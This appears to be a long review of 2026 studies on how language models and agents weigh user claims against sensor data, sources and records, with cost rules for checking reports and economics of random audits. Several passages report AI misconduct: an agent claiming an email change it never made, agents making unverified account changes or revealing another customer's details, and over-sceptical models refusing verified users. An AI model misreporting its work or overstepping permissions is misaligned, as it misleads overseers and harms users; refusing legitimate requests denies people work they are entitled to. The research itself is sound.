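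Making a model less sycophantic can also make it more likely to reject good corrections. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions, half of which were correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from the user and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. The figures rose to 27% and 98% when the source was described as trustworthy, so Opus 5 still rejected many correct suggestions and Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all the wrong ones. Prompts that warned against deferring to the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources. Deleting a small set of internal weights that supported sycophancy had the same effect in open models.

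Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found more separation between deference to sources and deference to users. In three open model families, Kumar could suppress either one with much less effect on the other. In seven of eight models, a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source flipped 45–88% of previously correct answers. The findings are compatible if the two mechanisms partly overlap. They suggest that a developer who trains a model to defer less to users should check separately how it treats text labelled as verified. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly found that models objected less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

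### When a sensor contradicts the user

In those experiments, a claim conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. In a health app, it may instead conflict with a measurement. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, May 2026) gives the example of a smartwatch whose motion data indicate walking while its wearer reports sitting at a desk. The paper defines *authority inversion* as a model systematically following the user when the designers meant the sensor to have priority.

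The study tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-35B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model saw sensor data and a user's claim that contradicted it, then chose one of four answers. The study's headline figure of 576 conflicts counts each of 144 activity cases four times, once per model. Another 108 cases covered smart homes and health.

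| Sensor data | How the data looked | Followed the user | Followed the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Unexplained decimals, such as a mean acceleration of 0.2801 | 90–100% | 0–2% |
| Smart home | Time-stamped events with room names | 63–92% | 8–38% |
| Health | Labelled values, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65 | 0–15% | 5–55% |

The ranges run from the lowest model's rate to the highest. In their text, Zhang and colleagues say the models followed the user 88.8–100% of the time on motion data, but 88.8 appears to be the difference between one model's rates for following the user and following the sensor. The largest model did no better than the smallest on motion data, though it followed the smart-home sensors more often than the others. With readable health data, the models rarely followed the user but often chose an answer that neither source supported, as Llama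 did in 83% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at the models' internal states, which are lists of several thousand numbers. Adding text to a prompt shifts this state, but only a shift in the few directions that distinguish the four answers can change the choice. The part of the shift in those directions was 3–8% of its total length for motion data and 7–17% for the user's sentence. A random shift would give about 3% in a typical model. The Llama model had not been trained to please people and still followed the user in about 90% of activity cases, so such training cannot be the whole explanation.

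They tried several fixes. Putting the sensor data into words raised Llama's overall accuracy from 4.0% to 15.5%, but left Qwen3-4B's at 15.1%. A more invasive method, *geometric authority calibration*, pulls the internal state in certain layers back towards what it was before the model saw either source. On motion data, this raised the two models' accuracy from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%.

That result is weaker than it sounds, since guessing among four answers would score 25%. The method seems to have made the models disregard the user without making them better at using the sensor data. It also lowered their accuracy when they had only sensor data, from 28.6–40.5% to 23.0–29.0%. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the models' internal state directly towards the correct answer, which fixed 80.2% of wrong choices. This helps locate where the decision happens, but using it as a repair would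 require already knowing the answer.

Two of the models could barely interpret the sensor data even when no user contradicted them, so siding with the user was not necessarily credulous. A listener who can understand only one of two sources should usually follow that one. The more serious fault is that a system built this way could appear to use a sensor that it cannot read. The models had to choose one of the four answers, so they had no way to indicate that they could not interpret the data.

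The sensor was also right in every case, so following the user always counted as an error. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, to test whether the models could use good sensor evidence at all. They generated the readings from statistical distributions and wrote the users' claims from templates. Real devices fail in ways that their users can sometimes explain. A model that always followed the electronic bottle caps in the Swiss transplant study, for example, would have wrongly marked many patients as missing doses. Zhang and colleagues say that users' reports should take priority on pain, fatigue and comfort, and that designers should set the priority openly for each application.

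The behavior of models with 4 to 35 billion parameters is also a poor guide to how the strongest systems behave. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found that the newest Claude and GPT models it tested never acted on a user's false claim that a record was empty when a search result contradicted it. But the search result contradicted the claim in plain terms, and nobody has reported testing those models on raw motion data.

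### Telling a correction from manipulation

A user who contradicts an assistant may be correcting a mistake. A test that counts only how often a model gives in to wrong users rewards a model that never changes its answer. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven models in October on disagreements where the user was right and on ones where the user was wrong.

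The researchers first found questions in law, health, science and other subjects that a model answered the same way several times, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong, using the same wording in both cases. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument.

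| Model | Gave in to a wrong "expert" | Gave in to a right "expert" | Gave in to a wrong user citing a book | Gave in to a right user citing a book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5% | 56% | 14% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% | 14% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 75% | 90% | 78% | 86% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66% | 88% | 81% | 91% |
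| Ministral 3 3B | 62% | 88% | 74% | 86% |

Basta and colleagues summarise each pair of rates with two numbers from signal detection theory. Write H for the share of right users to whom the model gives in and F for the share of wrong users. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The first number, d′, is larger when the model distinguishes better between right and wrong users. The second, c, is negative when the model gives in easily and positive when it resists. For GPT-6 Luna and a claimed expert, H is 61% and F is 7%, so d′ is about 0.27 + 1.50 = 1.8 and c is about 0.6. For DeepSeek, d′ is only about 0.5 and c is about −1.1. Llama gave in so often to everyone that neither number means much.

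The two GPT-6 models distinguished right users from wrong ones fairly well, and none of the others did. But the GPT-6 models also refused to accept what about four in ten correct "experts" told them. More forceful wording made them less likely to give in and had little effect on most of the other models. Citing a book had more effect. It made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and made four of the seven worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This is odd because the books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that could recognize real books could have used the citation as a clue.

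In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents. They were allowed to change the email address on an account only if the system confirmed the user's verification code. Five of the models never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each, even under pressure, and granted at least 98% of properly verified requests. These five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had abandoned correct answers so readily. A clear rule about which evidence counts and a trusted source for that evidence seem to have protected the models when their own judgment would not have done so.

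The two smallest models had different problems. Across all scenarios, Ministral 3B changed the address in 13% of conversations without any verification, mostly after the user claimed some authority. Ministral 8B rarely did this, but it refused half of the verified users, and in 20% of conversations with verified users it reported a change it had not made.

### Facts only the user could know

Basta and colleagues also tried to improve the models' judgment by instructing them to treat insistence or claimed status only as a reason to re-check an answer, and to change the answer only if an argument or fact survived the re-check. These instructions made GPT-6 Luna more reluctant to change its answers but no better at telling right "experts" from wrong ones. It gave in to wrong "experts" in 1% of cases instead of 7%, but to right ones in 32% instead of 61%. Llama improved when the user cited a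 book, giving in to 70% of wrong users instead of 96% while still accepting more than 96% of correct answers. The instructions had little useful effect on Ministral 3B.

Under the one exception in the instructions, the models had to accept facts that "only the user could know about their own situation". Basta and colleagues did not test this exception, because their questions, on subjects such as contract law and chemistry, had nothing to do with the user's private life. So there is no evidence on how the models would apply it, and this report has to rely on the findings on medicine-taking instead.

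The rule works well for inner states such as pain and belief, where an assistant has no better source than the user. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) describes models that, when a user states a false belief, correct the fact without acknowledging that the user holds the belief. Someone who says "I believe these tablets are poisoning me" is probably a reliable source on what they believe, even if they may be wrong about the tablets. An assistant that overlooks the belief may not find out why the person stopped taking the tablets.

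The rule fails for behaviour if accepting a fact means treating it as settled. In the VOICE trial, nobody watched the women at home, so each woman was the only person who could say from memory whether she had taken a tablet that week. Her yes should have raised a listener's estimate of the chance that she had taken one from 32% to 33%. If this doesn't count as a fact that only she could know, because a blood test could also settle it, then the rule covers almost nothing except inner states, and a model has to recognise which facts a distant laboratory could check. A patient also may not remember whether she took Wednesday's dose.

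The rule treats admissions and favourable claims alike, although the evidence for them differs greatly. Reports of missed doses deserve near-complete acceptance, since they were nearly always true in VOICE. If the chance that the woman with high blood pressure took her tablets properly starts at 50%, and her claim that she did has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, as in the Spanish dementia study, the chance rises to about 62%. An assistant that accepted her claim outright would put the chance at 100% and go on to discuss a fourth drug.

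There is still a good reason to include a line such as "Do not contradict users about their own lives" in a prompt. An assistant that estimates a 38% chance that she is wrong has no grounds for telling her that she is, and arguing with her would be rude and probably useless. But the instruction should not stop the assistant from allowing for missed doses when it decides what to recommend.

### Noticing bad evidence without using it

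To weigh a claim properly, a model has to detect its weaknesses and adjust its conclusion to account for them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) showed that models can do the first without the second. Models were given a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source backed its figure with an impossible statistic. In one version, a study of 2,400 customers had a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been about 3.5 points.

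All six models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think) identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they saw this claim alone and had to review its statistics. In the group chat, however, adding impossible numbers to a description of a sound method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid numbers did. Sonnet 4.5 once wrote that the interval was suspiciously narrow, but still moved its estimate most of the way to that source's figure.

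The models were less able to spot errors in the other subjects. They missed an impossible result in a marketing study in at least 77% of reviews, even when it was presented alone, so that failure was partly due to a lack of knowledge. Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics, including a checklist naming the exact errors. They conclude that these prompts produced only blanket scepticism, but their figures could also mean that two models became somewhat better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the dissenting source) to 1 (adopting its number), the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on that source by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.04 when they were valid. For Opus 4.5, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. However, a checklist that names the error in advance is not available in ordinary use.

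A model can also recognise which source has the better record and ignore that when choosing which report to believe. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often. They then swapped the two records and counted how many choices changed. In October, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better source at least 99% of the time. Swapping the records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and Qwen's by zero. The shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4.

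GPT-6 Sol did well on this measure, since always choosing the source with the better record is arguably correct when nothing else separates the two. But its choices shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 70 for GPT-5.4, when the researchers changed whether reports came from independent evidence. That could matter when a patient and her husband give the same account because he got his from her.

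### How far a good record reaches

An assistant that has found a user's reports about backups to be accurate must still decide whether to trust the same user about medicines. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) studied a version of this question using claims that nobody could check. Language models read about a village where one man had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. One of the men then endorsed an explanation for a local event, such as that a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground.

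Five of the six models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5-27B) rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed it. His record added at most 6 points to the ratings of explanations involving spirits. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, used his record for new river forecasts but hardly for anything else. When he said that he got his forecasts from a river spirit, all six models gave his record less weight on natural causes too, although his results were identical.

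Part of this could be a floor effect, because the models gave spirits almost no chance to begin with. Guan therefore asked them to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. The gap then closed for Qwen but remained for the other four models. The study shows where the models draw a boundary, but it cannot show that they draw it wrongly, because there is no correct answer about how far the record should reach. It also used only eight pairs of explanations from one invented village, which is a small basis for generalising.

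Adults in 24 countries had found vague New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. In a related test, the models generally found the spiritual leader more credible, but most switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary. The models seem to have matched the speaker to the style of the claim. These results don't settle how models treat reports of pain, which are also uncheckable but come from the one person who feels it.

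### Expectations about users

A model also starts with some idea of what users are like, which serves as a base rate. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed that idea directly. In a study from October, they trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum posts about people using AI. The documents described the same tasks but gave users different motives, such as helping others, finishing the job or exploiting people.

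The copy that had read about exploitative users inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. It also did not adjust its judgment to a user's history. The researchers showed the models a user's earlier requests, which suggested either good or bad motives, before a request that could serve either purpose. The other copies' suspicion was 26 to 29 percentage points higher after a bad history than after a good one, while the suspicious copy's did not differ. That copy suspected 99% of such requests without any history, which left little room for an increase, but a good history did not lower the rate either.

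Suspicion did not make this copy safer, since it helped somewhat less with harmless requests than the original model did and more with malicious ones. In a game where players send money and hope to get some back, it sent 8 cents of its $10 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The copy trained on helpful users was too trusting and sent the exploitative person $4.30 despite that record.

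These training sets were deliberately extreme, but even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed claims that users are exploitative 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that real accounts of misuse will enter the training data of future models. Such accounts focus on unusual users, so a model could greatly overestimate how often its own users are dishonest.

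### Judging whether a text is deceptive

These expectations would matter less if models could detect lies from wording. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write arguments for various statements and report whether they believed them. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. The language models they tested performed close to chance. The models labelled most texts truthful and often treated factual accuracy as a sign of sincerity. Larger models also showed this *truth bias*. When asked to reason step by step, the models were instead biased towards calling texts deceptive.

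*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes a similar instability in gpt-4o and llama3. Giving the models Levine's truth-default theory made them label more messages honest, whether or not the messages were true. Giving them a theory that liars avoid checkable details made them more suspicious in four of five collections of messages.

Truth bias works well enough for models, as it does for people, when most speakers are honest. An assistant should probably assign a likelihood ratio close to 1 to its impression that a message sounds evasive. It would do better to consider how often such claims are true and what the user stands to gain.

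### How close this comes to calibration

*Calibrated trust* means confidence in a report that matches how often such reports are true. Shapira and colleagues came closest to testing this by telling models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly. The models followed the source more often as the percentage rose, as they should, but whether they did so by the right amount depends on how sure they were of their own answers. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is 90% sure of its own should still be 69% sure after a source with an 80% record disagrees, so it should not switch.

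Across these experiments, models often responded more to the form of a claim than to its reliability. They gave too much weight to an invented textbook, a precise but impossible number, and a fluent sentence beside unreadable data. Instructions to be more careful usually changed how readily a model accepted claims from anyone, and only occasionally improved its ability to choose whose claims to accept. The better results came mostly from newer models or from settings with a clear rule and a trusted check.

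The researchers chose how often the simulated user would be wrong, so the published rates do not estimate how often assistants misjudge real users. In the sensor study the user was always wrong, so a model that never believed anyone could not have made the error the study measured. None of the experiments compared a model's belief in people's reports about their own behaviour with a reference measure for the same people.

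These studies also do not cover the strongest models available in December 2026. The sensor study tested models only up to 35 billion parameters, and the newest models in the work on impossible statistics were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol did well on some tests of source evaluation, but those tests used exam questions and invented disputes. Sol was also insensitive to independent evidence, so the parts of this skill may not all improve together.

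Data for a direct test already exist. Researchers could describe a patient from the Spanish dementia study who denies missing any doses, and ask a model for the probability that the pill count classed her as non-adherent. The correct answer is 15%. They could then ask again with the study's counts in the prompt, and for groups with other base rates. A model that answered 15% with the counts but 2% without them could do the arithmetic but would be starting from a wrong assumption about how patients report.

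## When to act on a report, ask again or check

An assistant that assigns the right probability to a user's report still has to decide whether to act as if the report were true, ask another question, look for independent evidence, or decline to act. The best choice depends on that probability, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time, effort or money a check would take.

### A rule for checking

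Suppose a user says that last night's backup completed and asks an agent to migrate a database, which will overwrite the original. The agent could first test the backup by restoring it somewhere safe. Six quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the report is false, which comes from the base rate and the likelihood ratio
- *L*, the loss from acting on a false report
- *d*, the chance that the check catches a false report
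- *C*, the cost of checking, including the user's time and any intrusion
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the chance that the check flags a true report
- *H*, the harm of a false alarm, such as a needless delay to the migration

If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is pL. If it checks first and goes ahead only when the check finds nothing wrong, its expected loss is

C + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fH.

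The middle term covers false reports that the check misses, and the last covers true reports that it flags. Comparing the two totals shows that the agent should check when

p·d·L > C + (1 − p)·f·H.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is what the check costs.

Suppose L = $1,000, C = $5, H = $200, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If 5% of such reports are false (p = 0.05), checking prevents an expected loss of $45 at an expected cost of $24, so the agent should check. If 1% are false, checking prevents an expected loss of $9 at an expected cost of $24.80, so the agent should go ahead without it. The expected loss prevented equals the expected cost when p is about 2.7%.

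When 1% of reports are false, false alarms account for 19.8 of the 24.8 in losses, so the check would do more harm than good even if it took no time or effort. Only about 8% of the reports it flagged would be false, and an agent that stopped at every flag would mostly be delaying honest users. The agent would do better to ignore the flags, which makes the check worthless because the agent would act the same way whatever the result. When 5% of reports are false, about a third of the flagged reports are false, which is enough to justify stopping.

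The rule compares checking only with acting at once. The table adds declining as an option, assuming that refusing an honest user also costs 200.

| Chance that the report is false | Expected loss if the agent acts | If it checks first | If it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 25.8 | 198 |
| 5% | 50 | 29 | 190 |
| 38% | 380 | 55.4 | 124 |
| 80% | 800 | 89 | 40 |

With these figures, checking is best when p is between about 2.7% and 62.5%. Above that range, the agent is better off declining without checking. In the 38% row, p is the chance that the woman with high blood pressure had not taken her tablets properly, given her report that she had. If the other figures applied to her, checking would still be best at a cost of 70 instead of 5. Nobody knows the true figures for her case, but a rough guess is enough when one option is so much better than the others.

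A follow-up question is also a check, but although it usually takes little effort, it exposes few false reports. A user who inferred from the schedule that the backup had completed will probably say yes again when the agent asks "Are you sure?" Suppose this question exposes 5% of false reports, makes 1% of honest users doubt themselves, and causes annoyance equal to a loss of 1. When 5% of reports are false, it prevents a loss of 2.5 but causes a loss of 2.9. Asking for the last line of the log might expose half of the false reports, raise false alarms about 5% of the true ones, and cause annoyance equal to a loss of 2. It would prevent a loss of 25 and cause a loss of 11.5. Restoring the backup still gives a larger net benefit (21 against 13.5), but the agent can ask about the log even when it has no access to the server.

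### Actions that can be undone

If the agent can reverse an action, a false report does less damage. Let *n* be the chance that someone notices the mistake in time and *R* the cost of reversing it. The loss from acting on a false report is then

nR + (1 − n)L.

Suppose the agent keeps the old database for a week, so that restoring it would cost 20, and someone has a 90% chance of noticing a problem in that time. The expected loss from a false report falls from 1000 to 118. At p = 5%, testing the backup would prevent a loss of only 5.3 and would still cost 24, so the agent can skip the test.

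That conclusion depends on someone noticing that the report was false. If the agent never mentions that it relied on an untested backup, the chance of that might be 30%. The expected loss from a false report is then 706, which makes the test worth doing after all. An agent can therefore make an action safer by telling the user what it assumed, as well as by keeping the action reversible. Many actions are only partly reversible. A patient can stop taking a fourth blood pressure drug, but that will not undo a fall the drug has already caused.

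### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter standard that uses no probabilities. They start from the claims that a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is exactly one such reservation, and "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" states its assumption openly. Before the user loses the chance to object, each claim must meet at least one of three conditions:

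- The agent has seen that the claim holds, because it is true in every situation that could have produced what the agent observed.
- The agent has put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user has settled it or explicitly told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

An unprompted statement from the user meets none of these conditions, so the agent must not delete the folder just because the user called it empty. It should check the folder if it can and otherwise ask the user.

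When the agent can check a record itself, this standard and the cost rule nearly always lead to the same action, because checking takes little effort and rarely raises a false alarm. They can differ when the agent can only ask. If a search tool shows only the first matching reservation, the standard requires the agent to ask every time, however rare duplicate names are. That seems right before cancelling a flight, but with hundreds of small requests a day, people may start to agree without reading the questions.

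The standard also treats the user's answer as final. This makes sense when she is asked which reservation to cancel, since that is her decision. It works less well for facts that she may have forgotten or want to hide. An interviewer in the VOICE trial who asked each woman whether she had used her tablets would have satisfied the second condition but learned almost nothing about her actual use.

### What agents did when records and users disagreed

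Zhao and colleagues gave agents requests like the one about Sophia Silva, each involving an irreversible action, and varied what the search showed. They tested 36 earlier agents and, separately, three of the newest models available in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents took the action.

| What the search showed | Earlier agents | Newest models |
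|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often acted even though the count showed that a second record existed. Most could report the count correctly when asked about it separately. The newest models always opened the second record when they saw the count, and then did not act.

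In the other set of tasks, the user asked for an action on a single record, such as deleting a folder, and said that nothing depended on that record. In half of the runs, a search result showed that something did. Of the 36 earlier agents, 31 ran these tasks, and the figures below are averages for the 27 that reliably acted when the user's claim was true.

| | The folder was empty | The search counted one item in it |
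|---|---|---|
| User said it was empty | Acted in 95% of runs | Acted in 28% |
| User said nothing about it | Acted in 83% | Acted in 67% |

The agents were much less likely to act when the user's claim was false than when the user had made no claim. Deleting a folder with one item in it is not necessarily wrong if the user never said it was empty. The agents seem to have compared the user's statement with the record, since they opened the folder's contents in 42% of runs with the false claim and 13% without it. They still acted on a false claim more than a quarter of the time, even with the contradicting count in front of them, although the newest models never did.

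A different claim had the opposite effect. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" although the search counted two, the share of runs in which reliable earlier agents acted rose from 65% to 78%. With this sentence, one of these agents, GLM-4.7, opened the second record in 5% of runs instead of 79%, and acted in 95% instead of 9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents test a claim about the record they are about to change, but accept the user's claims about any other record. The two sets of tasks also differed in subject and wording, so this is only one possible explanation.

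More reasoning helped at least one model. When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted in 96% of runs when there was only one record, so it had become more selective rather than just less likely to act.

Instructions had less consistent effects. A line in the prompt told agents to stop and ask when a description fitted several records or a record contradicted the user. With the count of two, this instruction cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 applied it selectively. Sixteen mostly stopped acting even when only one record matched, much like the models that became sceptical of everyone when told to be careful.

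The researchers also gave 13 earlier agents a version of the task in which they could undo the action. Agents that had held back became more willing to act, which is reasonable if they also tell the user about the second record. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing the count mentioned that record in at most half of those runs. In the irreversible version, one model mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after cancelling.

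### When no lookup can help

The newest models were cautious only when something warned them. When they saw no sign of a second record, they cancelled the first one almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent using the same lookups could have told whether a second record existed.

Suppose there is one reservation for Sophia Silva in one situation and two in another, but every lookup the agent is allowed to make gives the same result in both. The agent chooses each step from what it has seen so far. Until it asks the user something, it sees the same things in both situations, so it must be equally likely to cancel in either.

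If the lookups give slightly different results, the agent can do slightly better:

|P(acts, one record) − P(acts, two records)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the *total variation distance*, the most that the probability of any set of transcripts can differ between the two situations. If a stray detail reveals the second reservation in only 3% of runs, the presence of that reservation can lower any agent's probability of cancelling by at most 3 percentage points.

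The same reasoning applies to any safeguard that relies on the same lookups, such as a line in the prompt or a second model that reviews the decision. If it prevents 40% of runs from ending in a cancellation when there are two reservations, it also prevents 40% from doing so when there is only one. The experiments fit this reasoning. When the search showed only the first match, the cautious prompt made 23 of the 36 earlier agents at least 20 points less likely to act on a single record, and no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points between one record and two.

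Asking a follow-up question helps an assistant tell two situations apart only if the user would answer differently in each. Suppose one patient took her tablets and another did not, but both send the same message and would give the same answers to every question. An assistant that can only talk to them has to treat them alike, however intelligent it is. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from another source, such as a refill record or a urine test.

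Zhao and colleagues then tested the problem in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They added a second customer to 87 retail tasks, with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. The benchmark's search tool returns whichever customer comes first, which in the main condition was the wrong one. The 13 earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in 23% of conversations, or 26% when the simulated user knew their own street address. In most of these cases, the agents didn't ask whose account it was. Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40.

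A tool that returned both customers stopped the two newest models from changing the wrong account, and cut the rate at which earlier agents did so from 23% to 8%. But agents often read both profiles and then revealed the other customer's details. The best design returned no account until the user gave a street address that matched one of the two customers. With this design, no agent changed the wrong account or revealed the other customer's details, and the earlier agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The design rules out both errors if the user tells the truth, but it does not prove who the user is, because anyone who knows the address would get access.

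The experiment shows what happens when two customers share a name and zip code, but these rates do not show how often agents change the wrong account in practice. No two of the benchmark's 500 original customers share both, and only four of 418 lookup tools the researchers surveyed clearly returned just the first of several matches.

It also shows that an agent needs to ask a question whose answer can distinguish the possibilities. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 of their wrong changes after telling the user that something about the account was in doubt. In ten of these cases, the user's reply could not have distinguished the two accounts. In the other four, the user told the agent to continue with an account that the agent had called verified.

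### When the user has to do the looking

A support agent often cannot see the device it is trying to fix. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes 114 telecom tasks built around this problem. The agent can read and change the customer's account, but only the user, played by another language model, can operate the phone. The user has 15 functions for reading the phone's state, such as checking the status bar, and 15 for changing it, such as turning off airplane mode. The agent has to work out what is wrong, tell the user what to do, and rely on the user's description of the result.

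To see how much this dependence mattered, Barres and colleagues also let agents operate the phone themselves. When agents had to work through the user instead, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of giving instructions, so the gap does not measure how much harm false reports do. Agents did better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian who was easily flustered.

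The benchmark scores the phone's final state, regardless of what the user says. Operators of real systems could do the same wherever they can measure the outcome. During the conversation, an agent can approximate this check by asking the user to report a result rather than confirm an action. "What does the status bar show now?" is a better question than "Did you turn off airplane mode?" because a user who pressed the wrong button can answer yes to the second in good faith.

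The original scores are out of date. The 2025 models solved between a third and a half of the telecom tasks, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 83% to 97% in *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), depending on which model played the user. *UserProxyBench* tested the same agent with seven different models as the simulated user, on 375 tasks in telecom, airline, retail and banking. The agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%, and its retail score ranged from 59% to 89%. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so some of the variation is chance, but a developer who compared two agents using different simulated users could easily conclude that the worse agent was better.

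The simulated users also broke their own instructions in 24% of the conversations that counted as successes. Most often they volunteered information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the score, but it made the task easier, and in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. Some simulated users made false reports. One said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. Another said a picture message had gone through ("It worked!") when the last check had shown a failure, so asking for a result does not guarantee a true answer.

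Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulated users followed their instructions, not whether they behaved like people. Another language model did most of the judging, and it found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telecom conversations where the user never carried out a required action. False reports in these benchmarks therefore come from both the script and the simulator's mistakes. They can help test whether an agent notices a contradiction, but they cannot give a value of *p* for real customers.

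### Checking some reports and not others

An operator that receives thousands of similar reports can set one policy instead of deciding case by case. Economists have studied such policies under the name *costly state verification*, where one party knows the facts and the other must pay for a check to learn them.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm whose income an investor can see only through an audit. The two agree in advance on what the firm will pay and when there will be an audit. Suppose the firm owed 60 if it reported a middling year and 80 if it reported a good one, with no audit in either case. After a good year, it would report a middling one and pay 60. All reports that don't lead to an audit must therefore require the same payment, say 80. To pay less, the firm has to report a bad year and accept an audit,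 which it will do only if the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit is less than 80.

This looks like ordinary debt, where the borrower makes a fixed payment unless they go bankrupt, and Townsend proposed it as a reason simple debt is common. It also fits insurance with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only if the customer makes a claim. In both cases, the auditor checks the reports that would benefit the person making them.

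The same principle could guide an AI system. A patient renewing a blood thinner gets her prescription at once if she reports no bruising, so any checking should focus on that answer. Utah's proposal to require recent laboratory results would provide part of that check.

Townsend's model assumes that audits reveal the truth perfectly and that both sides keep to the contract. The second assumption is hard to satisfy, because if the threat of an audit keeps every firm honest, each audit only confirms what the firm said, and the investor will be tempted to skip it and save the money. Once firms expect the investor to skip audits, the threat no longer keeps them honest.

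Townsend also found that auditing at random can leave both sides better off than the best fixed rule. Random audits are cheaper because people may tell the truth to avoid a penalty even if the operator checks only some of them. Let *G* be what a person gains from a false report, *F* the penalty if an audit exposes it, *a* the chance of an audit, and *d* the chance that the audit catches the lie. A liar who is caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty, so lying does not pay if

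a·d·F > (1 − a·d)·G, or a > G / [d(G + F)].

Suppose a false refund claim is worth 100, the penalty is 400, and audits catch 90% of false claims. The operator then has to audit about 22% of claims to remove the expected gain from lying. At 5 per audit, this costs about 1.1 per claim, compared with 5 if every claim is audited. With no penalty beyond losing the refund, the required audit rate would be 111%, which is impossible. Even if the operator audited every claim, a person who lied would still gain on average, because audits miss some false claims.

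Penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If audits wrongly flag 10% of honest claims, each honest customer faces an average penalty of about 9, which is more than the operator saves by auditing at random. The formula also assumes that people know the audit rate and care only about money, but many would tell the truth without audits.

### What happened when Denmark audited taxpayers at random

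In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested audits on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The first round of audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority. Previous audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to deter.

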